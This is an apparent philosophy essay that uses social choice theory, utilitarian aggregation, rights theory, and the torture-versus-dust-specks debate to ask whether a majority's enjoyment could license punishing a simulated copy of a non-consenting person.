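# Can majority preferences license simulating and punishing a non-consenting identifiable individual?

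## The case and the terms needed to judge it

Preference aggregation means turning many people's preferences into one choice or one ranking, as elections do, or a group of friends picking a restaurant. The systematic study of these methods is called social choice theory. It began with Condorcet and Borda in eighteenth-century France and took off in the twentieth century with Kenneth Arrow, Amartya Sen and Duncan Black, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*. Its standard examples are choices among candidates or tax rates. A different kind of problem arises when people want someone else to be harmed.

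Critics of utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one that produces the most total well-being, have long based objections on preferences of this sort. Chang (2000), in *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare*, retells a case by the philosopher Bernard Williams in which a majority is so prejudiced against a minority that merely knowing the minority is there is unpleasant for them. If the minority is small enough and the prejudice strong enough, removing the minority may produce the most total well-being.

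Simulation makes a new version of the old case possible. Suppose someone could build a computer model of a named person's mind, most people would enjoy seeing the model punished, and the person objects. Does the majority's preference make the punishment acceptable? Anyone who designs an AI system to act on many people's combined wishes faces the same question. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) surveys this design task in terms of social choice theory, and *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* proposes giving each person influence over preferences that refer to her.

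### The base case

There are 1,000,001 people and two options: punish a simulation of one of them, P, or leave things as they are. The punishment would give 600,000 people 1 unit of enjoyment each, and 400,000 others do not care either way. It would also cause a loss of 200,000 units, with 190,000 from the simulated person's suffering and 10,000 from the frustration of P's wish that nobody copy her.

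| Who | How many | Change for each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who enjoy the punishment | 600,000 | +1 | +600,000 |
| People who are indifferent | 400,000 | 0 | 0 |
| P, the original | 1 | −10,000 | −10,000 |
| The copy | 1 | −190,000 | −190,000 |
| Sum | | | +400,000 |

A simulation of a person is a running computer model that reproduces a particular person's mind. P is the original, the person whose mind the builders model. The copy is the simulated person they make. The copy is not one of the 1,000,001 and has no vote. Whether such a copy could feel anything is a hard question, but the base case stipulates that this one does. It also stipulates that never having existed counts as zero, so the copy's suffering enters the sum at its full size.

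P is an identifiable individual. The 600,000 want a copy of her punished, and would gain nothing from punishing a copy of a stranger. That differs from wanting punishment for anyone who fits a description, such as anyone who robs a bank. People who want that may not know who will be punished, and could one day be punished themselves.

Consent is a person's agreement to what others do to her, and P has refused it. Refusing is more than not consenting, since someone who never hears of the plan has neither consented nor refused.

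### Voting, adding and requiring that nobody lose

The punishment would pass a majority vote, 600,000 to 1. It would still pass if every indifferent person voted with P (600,000 to 400,001), and giving the copy a vote would add one vote against the punishment.

Majority rule works normally in the base case, which has only two options. Its best-known defect, Condorcet's paradox, needs at least three, because it arises when one majority prefers x to y, another y to z, and a third z to x. Arrow's impossibility theorem, which also needs at least three options, generalises the problem by showing that no way of combining rankings meets five conditions that each look reasonable. With two options, the case for majority rule is strong. Kenneth May proved in 1952 that it is then the only rule that gives a result for every combination of votes, treats all voters alike (anonymity), treats both options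 alike (neutrality) and responds positively when voters change their minds. None of these conditions restricts what the votes are about, so anonymity gives P's ballot the same weight as anyone else's without stopping the others from voting about P.

Requiring a two-thirds majority would give up neutrality, since it favours leaving things as they are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this can be justifiable, as with the presumption of innocence in a jury trial. But it would help P only if there were too few enjoyers to meet the threshold. If the rule requires two thirds of all 1,000,001 people, 600,000 enjoyers are too few and 666,668 are enough.

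Majority rule also gives every vote the same weight, however much each voter has at stake. It maximises total utility when everyone's stake is the same. Harry Brighouse and Marc Fleurbaey showed in 2010 that when stakes differ, a vote maximises total utility if each person's vote is weighted in proportion to her stake. P's stake is 10,000 times that of an enjoyer, so her vote would have a weight of 10,000, and she would still lose. If the copy also had a vote, with a weight of 190,000, the tally would be 600,000 to 200,000. A utilitarian makes the same comparison by adding utilities, finds a net gain of 400,000, and approves the punishment.

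In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi gave an argument for adding up people's good that does not assume utilitarianism. *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk 2025) restates it with very little mathematics. Its main premise, Ex-Ante Pareto, concerns prospects, meaning chances of various outcomes. If one prospect is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall; if it is also better for someone, it is better overall. The argument also assumes that each person's good, and the overall good, follow expected utility theory, on which the value of a prospect is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability.

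Now take two people, Ann and Bob, each of whom may get a treat or go without. One coin toss gives both of them a treat on heads and neither of them a treat on tails. Another toss gives only Ann a treat on heads and only Bob a treat on tails. Each of them has an even chance of a treat either way, so the tosses are equally good for Ann and equally good for Bob, and by Ex-Ante Pareto they are equally good overall. Writing V for overall value:

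½ V(both) + ½ V(neither) = ½ V(Ann only) + ½ V(Bob only)

If V(neither) is set at zero, the value of both treats is the value of Ann's plus the value of Bob's. The same reasoning applies whatever the treat is, even if it is watching P's copy suffer.

As Gustafsson and Kowalczyk explain, the argument delivers a sum of utility numbers, which supports utilitarianism only if well-being is measurable, comparable between people, and linearly related to utility. Sen emphasized the last condition. If a unit of well-being instead adds more utility when a person is badly off, the same theorem leads to prioritarianism, which gives extra weight to the worse off. That would magnify the copy's loss in the base case, perhaps enough to reverse the result. But the loss would still be finite, and each new enjoyer would add a small gain to weigh against it.

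The more basic assumption is that different people's utilities can be compared. Arrow held that "interpersonal comparison of utilities has no meaning", and on his view the units in the table are meaningless. That criticism would rule out adding utilities across people but not voting, which requires only knowing which option each person prefers. The base case assumes the units are meaningful because the interesting question is what follows if they are.

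What follows is that no loss is ever too large. Let L be the loss and g the gain per enjoyer. Addition favours the punishment as soon as the number of enjoyers, n, is greater than L divided by g:

n > L / g

In the base case, 200,001 enjoyers are enough to outweigh the loss. If the copy's suffering were ten times worse, the total loss would be 1,910,000 units, and outweighing it would take 1,910,001 enjoyers. If each person's enjoyment were instead only a hundredth of a unit, it would take just over 20 million people to outweigh the original loss. Eight billion people with one unit each would outweigh any loss less than 40,000 times that of the base case.

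The utilitarian R. M. Hare replied to examples like this that no actual Nazis had desires intense enough to outweigh their victims' suffering. Chang answers that the example does not need intense desires, because one can raise the number of persecutors and lower the number of victims until the persecutors' combined desires outweigh the suffering. Hare also argued that ordinary moral intuitions are made for ordinary cases and may mislead us in fantastic ones. That seems fair, and a simulated punishment before 600,000 happy spectators is not an ordinary case. But as Chang points out, showing that an intuition might be wrong in such a case does not show that it is wrong.

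A Pareto improvement is a change that makes someone better off and no one worse off. The punishment leaves P worse off by 10,000 units, so a rule that permits only Pareto improvements forbids it, no matter how many people enjoy it.

This seems to be the protection P wants, but it comes from a stronger principle than the one economists usually have in mind. The Pareto principle, in the version Chang labels strong, holds that x is socially preferable to y if at least one person prefers x and no one prefers y. In the base case people's preferences conflict, so the principle ranks neither option above the other. Prohibiting the punishment requires a further rule that the status quo stays in place unless a change would leave nobody worse off. That rule gives everyone a veto, and P's veto protects her only because the status quo happens to suit her. If the punishment were already running, stopping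 it would leave 600,000 people one unit worse off each, so the same rule would forbid anyone to stop it. The rule would also let a single objector hold up a vaccination programme.

### Counting, outweighing and permitting

People who say that the majority's enjoyment cannot justify the punishment may mean that the enjoyment should not count, that it counts but does not outweigh the harm, or that the act is wrong even if the enjoyment does outweigh the harm.

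Ronald Dworkin's distinction between personal and external preferences is the usual starting point for deciding whether the enjoyment should count in the sum. A personal preference is about one's own enjoyment of goods or opportunities, and an external preference is about what other people get. The enjoyers' preference about P is external, and it is also antisocial if it comes from hostility such as malice, envy or sadism. But Chang observes that if "goods" include the satisfaction of external preferences, any external preference can be redescribed as a personal one. The enjoyer could say that she only wants a pleasant evening, and that P's copy is how she gets it. Dworkin therefore needs a narrower definition of a good.

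An example from Sen shows why the source of a pleasure might matter. In one society, the government takes from a richer person and gives to a poorer one. In another, it lets the poorer person torture the richer one, and the poorer person enjoys it. If each person ends up with exactly the same utility in both societies, a theory based only on utilities must treat the two as equally good. Sen took this as a reason to consider something besides utilities as well.

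One response is to refuse to count certain classes of preference when adding utilities, which Robert Goodin calls an input filter. This differs from giving those preferences less weight. Discounting the malicious enjoyment by 90 per cent would shrink the 600,000 units to 60,000, well short of the loss, but with 2,000,001 enjoyers the discounted enjoyment would outweigh the loss again. If the enjoyment had no weight, the number of enjoyers would not matter. For this reason Chang holds that a liberal theory has to exclude such satisfactions entirely.

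Whether the enjoyment can outweigh the loss depends on whether many people's small pleasures can be added together and weighed against one person's suffering. Someone can count every malicious pleasure at full value and still deny that 600,000 mild ones add up to a reason for making one person suffer terribly. She rejects the formula n > L / g, and would reject it even if the pleasures were innocent.

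In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick defended side constraints, limits on what may be done to a person that hold however much good breaking them would do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick’s Political Philosophy* gives the example that A may not kill B even if killing B is the only way to stop W from killing three other people. The protected person can waive some of these constraints, as a boxer waives the right not to be punched by agreeing to a match. A side constraint that can be waived this way is a consent constraint. If one covers making and punishing copies, P has not waived it.

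Compensating P would not obviously replace her consent. If each enjoyer gave up a sixtieth of a unit, P would have her 10,000 units back and the enjoyers would keep nearly everything. In one chapter Nozick allows people to cross another's boundaries without consent if they compensate her in full. Elsewhere he says that such a system uses persons as means, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the compensation view is hard to reconcile with the rest of the book. Compensating P also would not help the copy. Nozick left open whether constraints give way when respecting them would mean "catastrophic moral horror", but 600,000 people each going without a unit of enjoyment is hardly such a horror.

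It matters which of these claims a defender of P makes, because each protects P against different things. If external preferences are excluded, the sum in the base case drops to a loss of 200,000, so the punishment is not justified. But if a firm that stages the punishment earns its owners and staff 200,001 units of ordinary personal benefit, the sum favours it again. A side constraint would still forbid it, but doesn't settle whether malicious enjoyment has any value. Someone could accept the constraint and still think the 600,000 missing out on their enjoyment is bad in one small respect.

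In the base case, P is alive and innocent, and her copy suffers. In other versions, P could be dead or guilty of something terrible, or the copy could feel nothing.

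## Can many small pleasures outweigh one person's suffering?

The base case gives each enjoyer's pleasure its full value, even though the pleasure comes from watching someone suffer. Jeremy Bentham, who first set out utilitarianism systematically, held that such pleasure has value. A footnote in his *Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789) discusses a man who acts from malice, envy or cruelty, motivated by the pleasure he takes in an adversary's pain. Bentham wrote that "even this wretched pleasure, taken by itself, is good", and that until bad consequences arrive, it is "as good as any other that is not more intense".

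Bentham conceded that malicious pleasure may be faint or short and must be impure, by which he meant that pain is likely to follow it. But these concessions concern only the amount of pleasure and its consequences. They do not make a unit of malicious pleasure worth less than a unit of any other kind, so all 600,000 units count in the base case.

In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill discussed people who treat any conduct they dislike as an injury to themselves, such as a religious bigot who complains that other people's worship offends him. Mill answered that there is "no parity" between a person's feeling for his own opinion and the feeling of someone who takes offence at it, just as there is none between "the desire of a thief to take a purse" and the desire of the right owner to keep it.

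The comparison with a thief and a purse works because the purse already belongs to someone. The thief may want it more than its owner does, but nobody thinks a court should weigh the two desires before deciding who gets it. P's opinions belong to her in the same sense, but the enjoyers could dispute whether a computer model of her mind does too. The comparison also leaves open whether the thief's desire counts for nothing or only for less than the owner's. If it only counts for less, enough thieves could still outweigh one owner. Mill did allow people to act on a low opinion of someone, "not to the oppression of his individuality, but in the exercise of ours", so the 600,000 may avoid P and warn their friends about her.

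### Whether the sadist gains anything

Some defenders of utilitarianism have tried to avoid the problem by denying that sadists benefit from their pleasure. Geoffrey Scarre argued that well-being requires self-respect, that self-respect requires respect for others, and that someone who enjoys another person's suffering fails to respect that person. If so, sadistic pleasure can't add to anyone's well-being. Hugh Upton replied in *Scarre on Evil Pleasures* (2009) that such pleasures may plausibly undermine self-respect only partly.

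I think Iain Law (2008) gives a better reply in *Evil Pleasure is Good for You!* He imagines three people near a public torture session: a good person who is sickened by the sight, a sadist who watches and enjoys it, and an equally committed sadist who walks past without noticing. Law grants that the good person has the best life of the three. But the sadist who walked past is worse off than the one who watched, because he has all the same defects and also missed the pleasure. One could object that watching made the other sadist more depraved, so Law supposes that both are already as depraved as they can get.

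The enjoyment probably benefits the spectators, but it might still have no moral weight. In *Conscientious Sadism* (2021), Richard Chappell asks whether it would be good, bad or neutral to switch off the spectators' pleasure if the torture were going ahead anyway. He is inclined to say it would be good if the spectators are malicious. But he also imagines "incidental sadists", who have no desire for anyone to suffer and would prefer to get the same pleasure some other way, but who happen to get it from seeing suffering because of a psychological quirk. Switching off their pleasure seems bad to him, which suggests that he objects to the malice rather than the pleasure itself.

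To test how far this goes, a reader of Chappell's post imagined that the only way to end the pleasure of a colossal number of malicious sadists was to torture a second innocent person. The reader thought that would be perverse, and it's hard to disagree. Yet if each malicious pleasure is bad, however slightly, and small bads add up, then with enough sadists the second torture would be justified. Someone who rejects that conclusion is objecting to adding up small bads, as well as to malicious pleasure.

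Excluding malicious preferences from the sum, as several philosophers have proposed, would leave in the pleasure of incidental sadists. If all 600,000 were incidental sadists, the total would still favour punishing the copy.

### The convention of sadists

In a well-known classroom exercise about utilitarianism, the International Society of Sadists is holding its convention in Philadelphia, and the entertainment committee considers taking a stranger off the street and torturing that person in front of all the members. One member is taking a philosophy course and wants to be sure that this would be moral, so the committee consults J. J. C. Smart's essay in *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (Smart and Williams 1973). According to Smart, the only reason to do one thing rather than another is that it will make people, or perhaps all sentient beings, happier. The members reason that their combined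 happiness will exceed the stranger's misery, especially since they will keep the torture secret, and they set off to find someone.

In *Justice* (2009), Michael Sandel describes an ancient version of this problem, in which Romans throw Christians to the lions to entertain a crowd. He notes that a utilitarian might reply that such games may frighten people who could be the next victims, and that they may coarsen the spectators' habits and lead to violence in the streets.

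In the base case, the punishment produces a net gain of 400,000 units, and there are 1,000,000 people besides P. If fear of being next causes them an average loss of more than 0.4 units each, the total becomes negative. That could easily happen if the organisers picked victims at random and in public. The sadists avoid it by keeping their convention secret. Secrecy is unnecessary in the base case, because the crowd wants P punished and would gain nothing from punishing anyone else. The others have no reason to fear being next unless the crowd comes to dislike one of them.

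Any callousness the spectators learn would have to cause more than 400,000 units of further harm to reverse the result. It might, but the example can include spectators who are already as callous as Law's two sadists, or who go home calmer than they came. Law also considers whether sadists resemble addicts, who feel a brief thrill and then guilt and self-loathing. Guilt would reverse the result if it did more than two thirds of a unit of harm to each person who enjoyed the torture. Law finds this defence "worryingly contingent", since it makes the torture wrong only because sadists happen to hate themselves afterwards.

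A utilitarian could also say that there are better uses for the computer. Suppose it could instead put on a concert that gives 600,000 people one unit each and hurts nobody. That is better than the punishment, which produces a net 400,000 units. But this only helps P if there isn't time for both. With two free evenings, a concert on one and a punishment on the other produces more than the concert alone. And in Chappell's case, the sadists would gladly take a pleasure without a victim, but none is available.

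All these replies could be true of any punishment people are likely to stage, and a utilitarian could sensibly support a flat ban for that reason. Sandel objects that if these calculations are the only reasons against feeding people to lions, something morally important seems to be missing. Law makes the objection more precise. He says the examples show that under utilitarianism even one sadist's pleasure counts in favour of the act, though they are too contrived to show that the theory often gives the wrong answer. In his own example, a gang rape, the act is wrong under utilitarianism, but each additional rapist's pleasure very slightly strengthens the case for permitting it, whereas most of us think each additional rapist makes it worse.

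Anyone who consistently follows Smart's principle must accept the sadists' conclusion if the facts are as the committee believes. Smart defended the principle by arguing that moral rules which ignore consequences must sometimes lead to "avoidable human misery". That is a serious objection to a rule that forbids some rescue, but it has less force here, because cancelling the torture would deprive the sadists of an evening's pleasure without leaving anyone in misery. Still, some people accept the general point that enough small pleasures can outweigh terrible suffering. In a 2026 online discussion, a commenter compared two worlds. In the first, a gigantic number of people suffer terribly while infinitely many others have lives barely better than nothing. In the second, the same gigantic number of people are extremely happy and nobody suffers. The commenter chose the first.

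### Denying that small gains add up

In *Should the Numbers Count?* (1977), John Taurek rejected adding together different people's losses. He imagined having a supply of a drug that could save either one person who needs all of it or five people who need a fifth each. Taurek would toss a coin, to give each of the six an equal chance. He reasoned that none of the five stands to lose more than one life, just as many people's minor headaches do not add up to a migraine for anyone.

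If Taurek is right, the majority's 600,000 one-unit pleasures in the base case can't be added up to 600,000 units. Each enjoyer would lose at most one unit if the punishment were called off, while the copy would lose 190,000 if it went ahead. But Taurek's view also requires tossing a coin between saving one stranger and saving a million, which most people find unacceptable.

In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), T. M. Scanlon describes an accident at a television station during a World Cup match. Heavy equipment has fallen on Jones in the transmitter room, crushing his hand and giving him extremely painful electric shocks. Rescuing him would mean turning off the transmitter for fifteen minutes, and the match has an hour to go. His injuries won't get worse if the station waits. Scanlon thinks it should rescue him at once, whether a million people are watching or a hundred million. In his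 theory, each objection to a way of acting must be made from one person's point of view, and no viewer could object to anything close to what Jones is going through.

By contrast, a theory that adds up everyone's benefits and harms implies that we should leave Jones where he is if the audience is large enough. The philosopher J. Hart notes that this holds even if each audience member stands to suffer only a fleeting itch.

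P's copy has an even better case than Jones, because the people who run the copy would be causing its suffering for the audience's benefit. In Jones's case, the viewers' pleasure in the football is innocent, and the station did not drop the equipment on him to entertain them.

Scanlon thought that numbers sometimes matter. Suppose a rescuer can save either one stranger or two others from the same harm. If the rescuer treats the case like one against one, the additional person can object that her presence made no difference. Scanlon suggested that a similar argument might apply to large groups whose claims are only somewhat weaker than the claim on the other side. *On the Moral Importance of Numbers* points out that even defenders of non-aggregative reasoning admit that some aggregation may be needed in such cases.

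Alex Voorhoeve (2014), in *How should we aggregate competing claims?*, turned this thought into a rule. He began with two common judgments. Many people would save a large number from being permanently bedridden rather than save one person from death. Many would also save one person from death rather than save any number from a very minor harm. Voorhoeve's rule, which he calls Aggregate Relevant Claims, fits both. As Patrick Tomlin sets it out in *On Limited Aggregation*, it has five parts:

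1. Everyone whose well-being is at stake has a claim to be helped. Someone with nothing at stake has no claim.
2. Claims compete if and only if it is impossible to satisfy them together.
3. A claim is stronger the more the help would increase the person's well-being, and the lower the level from which the increase would start.
4. A claim is relevant if and only if it is strong enough relative to the strongest claim that competes with it.
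5. One should choose an alternative that satisfies the greatest sum of relevant claims, weighting each by its strength.

The fourth part needs some account of what counts as "strong enough". Voorhoeve asks what a person could permissibly do for herself. She may save herself from being permanently bedridden even if this means failing to save a stranger's life, but she may not let the stranger die to spare herself a sore throat. Only claims like the first are relevant to a death.

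In the base case, the copy has a claim of 190,000 units and each enjoyer has a claim of 1. Nobody may let a stranger suffer that badly to make her own evening slightly nicer, so the enjoyers' claims are irrelevant, however many enjoyers there are, and the rule forbids the punishment. Even if the copy has no claims before anyone makes it, P already exists, and an enjoyer's claim is only a ten-thousandth of hers, so the enjoyers' claims would still be irrelevant. The rule would also stop incidental sadists, because the result doesn't depend on malice.

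Suppose instead that the penalty is mild. The copy gets a public scolding that harms it by 5 units, and P still objects but minds by only 1 unit. An enjoyer's claim is now a fifth of the copy's. People often keep small comforts when giving them up would do a stranger five times as much good, and we don't usually think this is wrong. If that makes the enjoyers' claims relevant, the totals are 600,000 against 6 and the scolding goes ahead, as it would with only seven enjoyers. P's refusal counts for no more than that 1 unit, because none of the five parts includes consent.

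An organiser could get round this rule by replacing one terrible punishment with 38,000 scoldings, each before a different audience of 15. The rule approves each scolding because it produces 15 units of enjoyment against a loss of 6. By the end, 570,000 people have had one unit of enjoyment each, and the copy has lost 190,000 units. The rule would have forbidden the same series if the organiser had proposed it as a single plan. I think we have to judge the series as a whole, but then nobody can judge one scolding without knowing how many others there have been and will be, and a different organiser might be running each of them.

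### From torture to dust specks

A more general objection starts from the fact that harms can differ by very small degrees. Alastair Norcross pressed it in *Comparing Harms* (1997), defending the view that some number of mild headaches is worse than one person's death. He pointed out that we already seem to accept trades of this kind. A lower speed limit would save lives and slightly inconvenience a great many drivers, yet few people think it is wrong not to have one. Sandel describes how two economists put a price on the trade after the United States raised its limit from 55 miles per hour. They valued the time saved at $20 an hour, divided the total by the number of additional deaths, and got $1.54 million per life.

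The speed limit is an imperfect match for the base case. Each driver who gets home sooner also takes on a small part of the risk and might reasonably think the time saved is worth it, while P gets nothing from the punishment.

Eliezer Yudkowsky gave the best-known version of the problem in a 2007 blog post, *Torture vs. Dust Specks*. He asked whether it is worse for one person to be tortured for fifty years or for 3^^^3 people to each get a barely noticeable speck of dust in the eye. 3^^^3 is a tower of exponents, 3 to the power of 3 to the power of 3 and so on, containing more than seven trillion 3s. Yudkowsky thought the specks were worse.

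In March 2026 a pseudonymous blogger defended him. Bentham's Bulldog (2026), in *Infinite Dust Specks Are Worse Than One Torture*, starts with one person in agony. Make the agony very slightly milder but give it to 100,000 times as many people, and surely things have got worse. Do the same again, and they have got worse again. After enough steps the pain is no worse than a dust speck, and the result is worse than the agony at the start. The argument has only two premises:

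- Replacement: making a pain slightly milder and giving it to 100,000 times as many people makes things worse.
- Transitivity: if one outcome is worse than another, and that other is worse than a third, the first is also worse than the third.

Bentham's Bulldog adds that Michael Huemer, Dustin Crummett and Philip Swenson accept the conclusion without being utilitarians.

A person could accept Bentham's Bulldog's argument in full and still think that 600,000 small pleasures, or eight billion, are too few to justify torturing anyone. If the copy's loss of 190,000 units shrinks by 1 per cent at each step, it takes 1,210 steps to get down to a single unit. If the number of people also grows by a factor of 100,000 each time, the number in the last group is a 1 followed by 6,050 zeros. The base case has 600,000. To reach the end of the chain with only that many people, one would have to say that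 a harm 1 per cent smaller is worse when it falls on just 1.1 per cent more people. Someone who already believes in adding will say so, but this is much less obvious than Replacement.

The chain also consists entirely of pains, whereas the enjoyers would only miss a pleasure if nobody punished the copy. One could hold that small pains add up to something terrible while missed pleasures don't.

This doesn't support limited aggregation, which holds that no number of trivial claims can outweigh a serious one. Limited aggregation also leads to circular preferences along the chain. Each group's claims are relevant to those of the group before it, so at each step it favors sparing the larger group. But the last group's claims are irrelevant to the first person's, so it favors sparing the first person over the last group.

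Bentham's Bulldog thinks circular preferences are a disaster. Someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A will pay a penny for each swap and end up where she started, three pence poorer. A defender of limited aggregation can reply that the rule is for choosing whose claims to meet given the available options, not for ranking how good outcomes are. The single victim's claim can then be a reason to choose the specks, even if they are worse in total. I find this reply attractive, but it doesn't remove all of the difficulty. Bentham's Bulldog cites an argument by Theron Pummer that giving up transitivity still leaves a strange sensitivity somewhere along the chain.

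Suppose that, in the base case, a claim is relevant only if it is at least a thousandth as strong as the strongest claim against it, which puts the threshold at 190 units. If each enjoyer gained 190 units, 1,053 of them would be enough to justify the punishment, but if each gained 189, eight billion would not be. Letting claims lose weight gradually as they get smaller would make this cutoff less abrupt. But as with a discount on malicious pleasure, enough small claims would still justify the punishment unless the weight reached zero at some point.

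### The debate in 2026

Several people who replied to Bentham's Bulldog argued that sharp thresholds are not strange. One commenter, Elif, said that pain comes in a few distinct levels, from ignorable irritation to pain so bad that nothing matters except making it stop. On her view, a trillion irritations never amount to one case of agony. The follow-up post, *Comments on Torture vs. Dust Specks* (2026), reports a similar point from Avi Parrack about water. If you keep adding water to a thimble and warm it slightly each time, it all eventually boils away, even though it looks as though you will always have more.

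Bentham's Bulldog answers that water boils because heating sets off a physical process at a particular temperature, and that moral importance does not work like that. This reply seems a little hasty, because if agony were a different kind of state, the sufferer would also change physically, and moral importance could change as a result. The harder question is whether that change could be important enough to stop many small pleasures from outweighing the agony.

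Another commenter put this to Elif with an example. Suppose that holding a hand in water at 53°C reaches the worst level of pain after exactly a minute. We can either have everyone on Earth do it for 59.9 seconds, or give one person a 1 in 10^100 chance of having to do it for 60.1 seconds. If the worst level matters infinitely more than lesser pain, it's better to put eight billion people through the shorter ordeal than to take that risk. Elif wrote that she was "still thinking about it", which I think was a fair answer because the example is very hard for her view.

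Ibrahim Dagher proposed a different solution, which he calls bounded aggregation. Each additional person who suffers a given minor pain adds less to the total, which approaches a ceiling but never passes it. If enjoyment works the same way and the ceiling for one-unit pleasures is, say, 150,000 units, no audience could outweigh the copy's loss. Dagher still gives the ordinary additive view a probability of about 0.4.

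Bentham's Bulldog objects that if all pains work this way, torture does too, and one more torture hardly matters when enough others are already happening far away. This result is especially uncomfortable for simulations because software is easy to duplicate. On this view, once a firm had tormented a million copies of P, tormenting another would make things hardly any worse. Dagher says that a bounded view can avoid part of the objection by treating each later pain as just as bad as the first and having overall value level off instead. But each additional copy would still make less difference to overall value.

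Echoing Taurek, Elif argued that a trillion specks in a trillion eyes are separate events, and that there is no "Super-Observer" who feels them all. The other commenter answered that the painless death of everything on Earth would be a catastrophe even though nobody would feel it. A simpler objection is that no one feels the sum of five tortures either, yet five tortures are surely worse than one. Anyone who cites separateness as a reason not to add the enjoyers' pleasures together needs to explain why we may add the tortures, which the idea of relevance was supposed to do.

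An argument about risk worried Dagher most. Bentham's Bulldog, following Huemer, compares saving everyone on Earth from a stubbed toe with an unimaginably small chance of saving one person from torture. Preventing the stubbed toes seems better. But if people in enough galaxies all make that choice, somebody will almost certainly be tortured. Anyone who denies that small harms can outweigh a torture therefore seems forced to accept that even the tiniest risk of torture outweighs those harms. The same would apply to small pleasures, so eating an ice cream would be a mistake if it raised your chance of being tortured by one in a googolplex.

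Elliott Thornley makes the point by asking us to imagine, much as Harsanyi did, that nobody knows who they will be. If the risk of torture is small enough, everyone would be better off taking it than getting a speck for certain, so we should choose the risk on their behalf. Elif used the same device and reached the opposite conclusion, since she would never take the gamble. I suspect most people take similar gambles whenever they cross a road to buy something they don't need.

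In the base case, this reasoning supports the punishment. Suppose that each of the 1,000,001 people is equally likely to occupy any place in the story, and that whoever turns out to be P bears the copy's loss as well as her own. Each person then has about a 60 per cent chance of gaining one unit and about a one-in-a-million chance of losing 200,000. The expected gain is 0.6 minus 0.2, or 0.4 units, so everyone who cares only about expected well-being would agree to the punishment.

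But no one is offering P this gamble. The enjoyers want her in particular, so everybody knows that she will lose and has no chance of gaining. Applying the lottery argument to her case requires the further premise that punishing P is no worse than punishing someone the lottery picked. The outcome may well be no worse, since both cases contain the same amount of suffering and enjoyment. It is much less clear that the others are equally entitled to punish her, because she would have agreed to take her chances in the lottery but has refused here.

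## Individual rights and majority choice in Sen and Nozick

P has refused, but so far her refusal has settled nothing. A right would let her decide whether anyone may simulate her, whatever the other million people prefer.

Sen (1970), in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, began with a common complaint that majority decision is illiberal. If someone wants pink walls in her own bedroom, she should be able to have them even if most people would like them white. The base case supports this complaint without any theorem, because P loses by 600,000 votes to 1. Sen showed that keeping majority rule for public matters and letting each person decide her own private ones does not solve the problem, because even a tiny private sphere can conflict with the Pareto principle, which in its weakest form applies only when everyone agrees.

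### Sen's theorem

Sen considered rules that turn individual rankings into a social ranking, and he imposed three conditions on them:

- Unrestricted domain: the rule must work for every combination of rankings that people could have, including spiteful and foolish ones.
- Weak Pareto principle: if everyone strictly prefers x to y, society prefers x to y.
- Minimal liberty: at least two people are each decisive over at least one pair of options. A person is decisive over x and y if society must prefer x whenever she does, and y whenever she does.

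He proved that no rule can meet all three and always leave an option that society ranks below no other.

To see why, suppose there is a second person, Q, who is happy for the organisers to simulate him. The organisers have three options. In o, they simulate nobody. In p, they simulate P and punish the copy. In q, they do the same with Q. Suppose also that the copies feel nothing, so only the originals' wishes are at stake, and that for now only P and Q have a say.

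P finds the show degrading, so her first choice is to have no show. But she thinks Q would revel in the attention, and she would rather appear herself than let him appear. She ranks the options o, p, q. Q thinks a public humiliation would do P good, so his first choice is for her to appear. If she doesn't, he would rather appear himself than have no show. He ranks the options p, q, o.

1. The only difference between o and p is whether the organisers simulate P, so P is decisive over that pair. She prefers o, so society prefers o to p.
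2. The only difference between o and q is whether they simulate Q, so Q is decisive over that pair. He prefers q, so society prefers q to o.
3. P and Q both prefer p to q, so by the weak Pareto principle society prefers p to q.

Society therefore prefers p to q, q to o, and o to p. Whichever option it picks, it prefers another.

The two rights in this example cover pairs that share an option, o. If the pairs had no option in common, a similar cycle would run through four options. If both people were decisive over the same pair, their rights would contradict each other whenever they disagreed about it, even without the Pareto principle. Sen's own example had the same structure as the case of P and Q, but involved a copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. A prude would rather read the book himself than expose a lewd man to it, and the lewd man would most enjoy making the prude read it.

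If a million more people are added, the proof works only if all of them strictly prefer p to q. In the base case, 400,000 people do not care what happens to P, and if even one of them is also indifferent between p and q, the weak principle does not apply. The strong version that Chang describes still applies as long as nobody prefers q, so indifferent bystanders would not prevent this.

Majority voting defeats P because others outnumber her. In Sen's example nobody outnumbers her, and her own preference for p over q is one of the preferences that conflict with her right. So anyone who designs a rule for combining preferences has to decide what to do when a person's right conflicts with something everyone, including that person, wants.

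### Changing which preferences count

Sen blamed the Pareto principle. Suzumura (2007), in *Choice, Opportunities, and Procedures*, explains how Sen turned this diagnosis into a rule in 1976. Under this rule, a person is liberal if she asks society to count only those of her preferences that fit with what other people want in their own private spheres. P's and Q's preferences about their own spheres rank q above o and o above p. P's preference for p over q conflicts with that order, so if she is liberal, she withdraws it. The preference for p over q is then no longer unanimous, and society simulates Q, who is willing.

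One liberal is enough, because unanimity ends as soon as one person drops out. She also keeps all her preferences about her own sphere, so she "need not die a martyr" for liberalism, as Suzumura puts it.

One liberal makes almost no difference against a majority. If P had no right, and the enjoyers could withdraw their votes out of respect for what she wants, it would take 599,999 withdrawals to produce a tie. Sen's rule reconciles P's right with unanimity, but it assumes that she has the right.

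Julian Blau (1975) looked at how strongly people hold their preferences about each other. He calls a person meddlesome if she opposes someone else's private choice and cares more about that choice than about her own. Q is meddlesome because the two options he is decisive over, q and o, are next to each other in his ranking, while p and o are at opposite ends. P is meddlesome too, because she minds the step from o to q more than the step from o to p. Blau showed that with two people, Sen's conflict arises only if both are meddlesome. If society ignored their meddlesome views when comparing p with q, the conflict would disappear.

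This diagnosis fits P and Q well, but it applies to very few of the 600,000. Each of them would get a single unit from watching the punishment and presumably cares more about her own religion or career. By Blau's test she isn't meddlesome, so her preference still counts. Ronald Dworkin's proposal would exclude it, along with all other external preferences, however mild.

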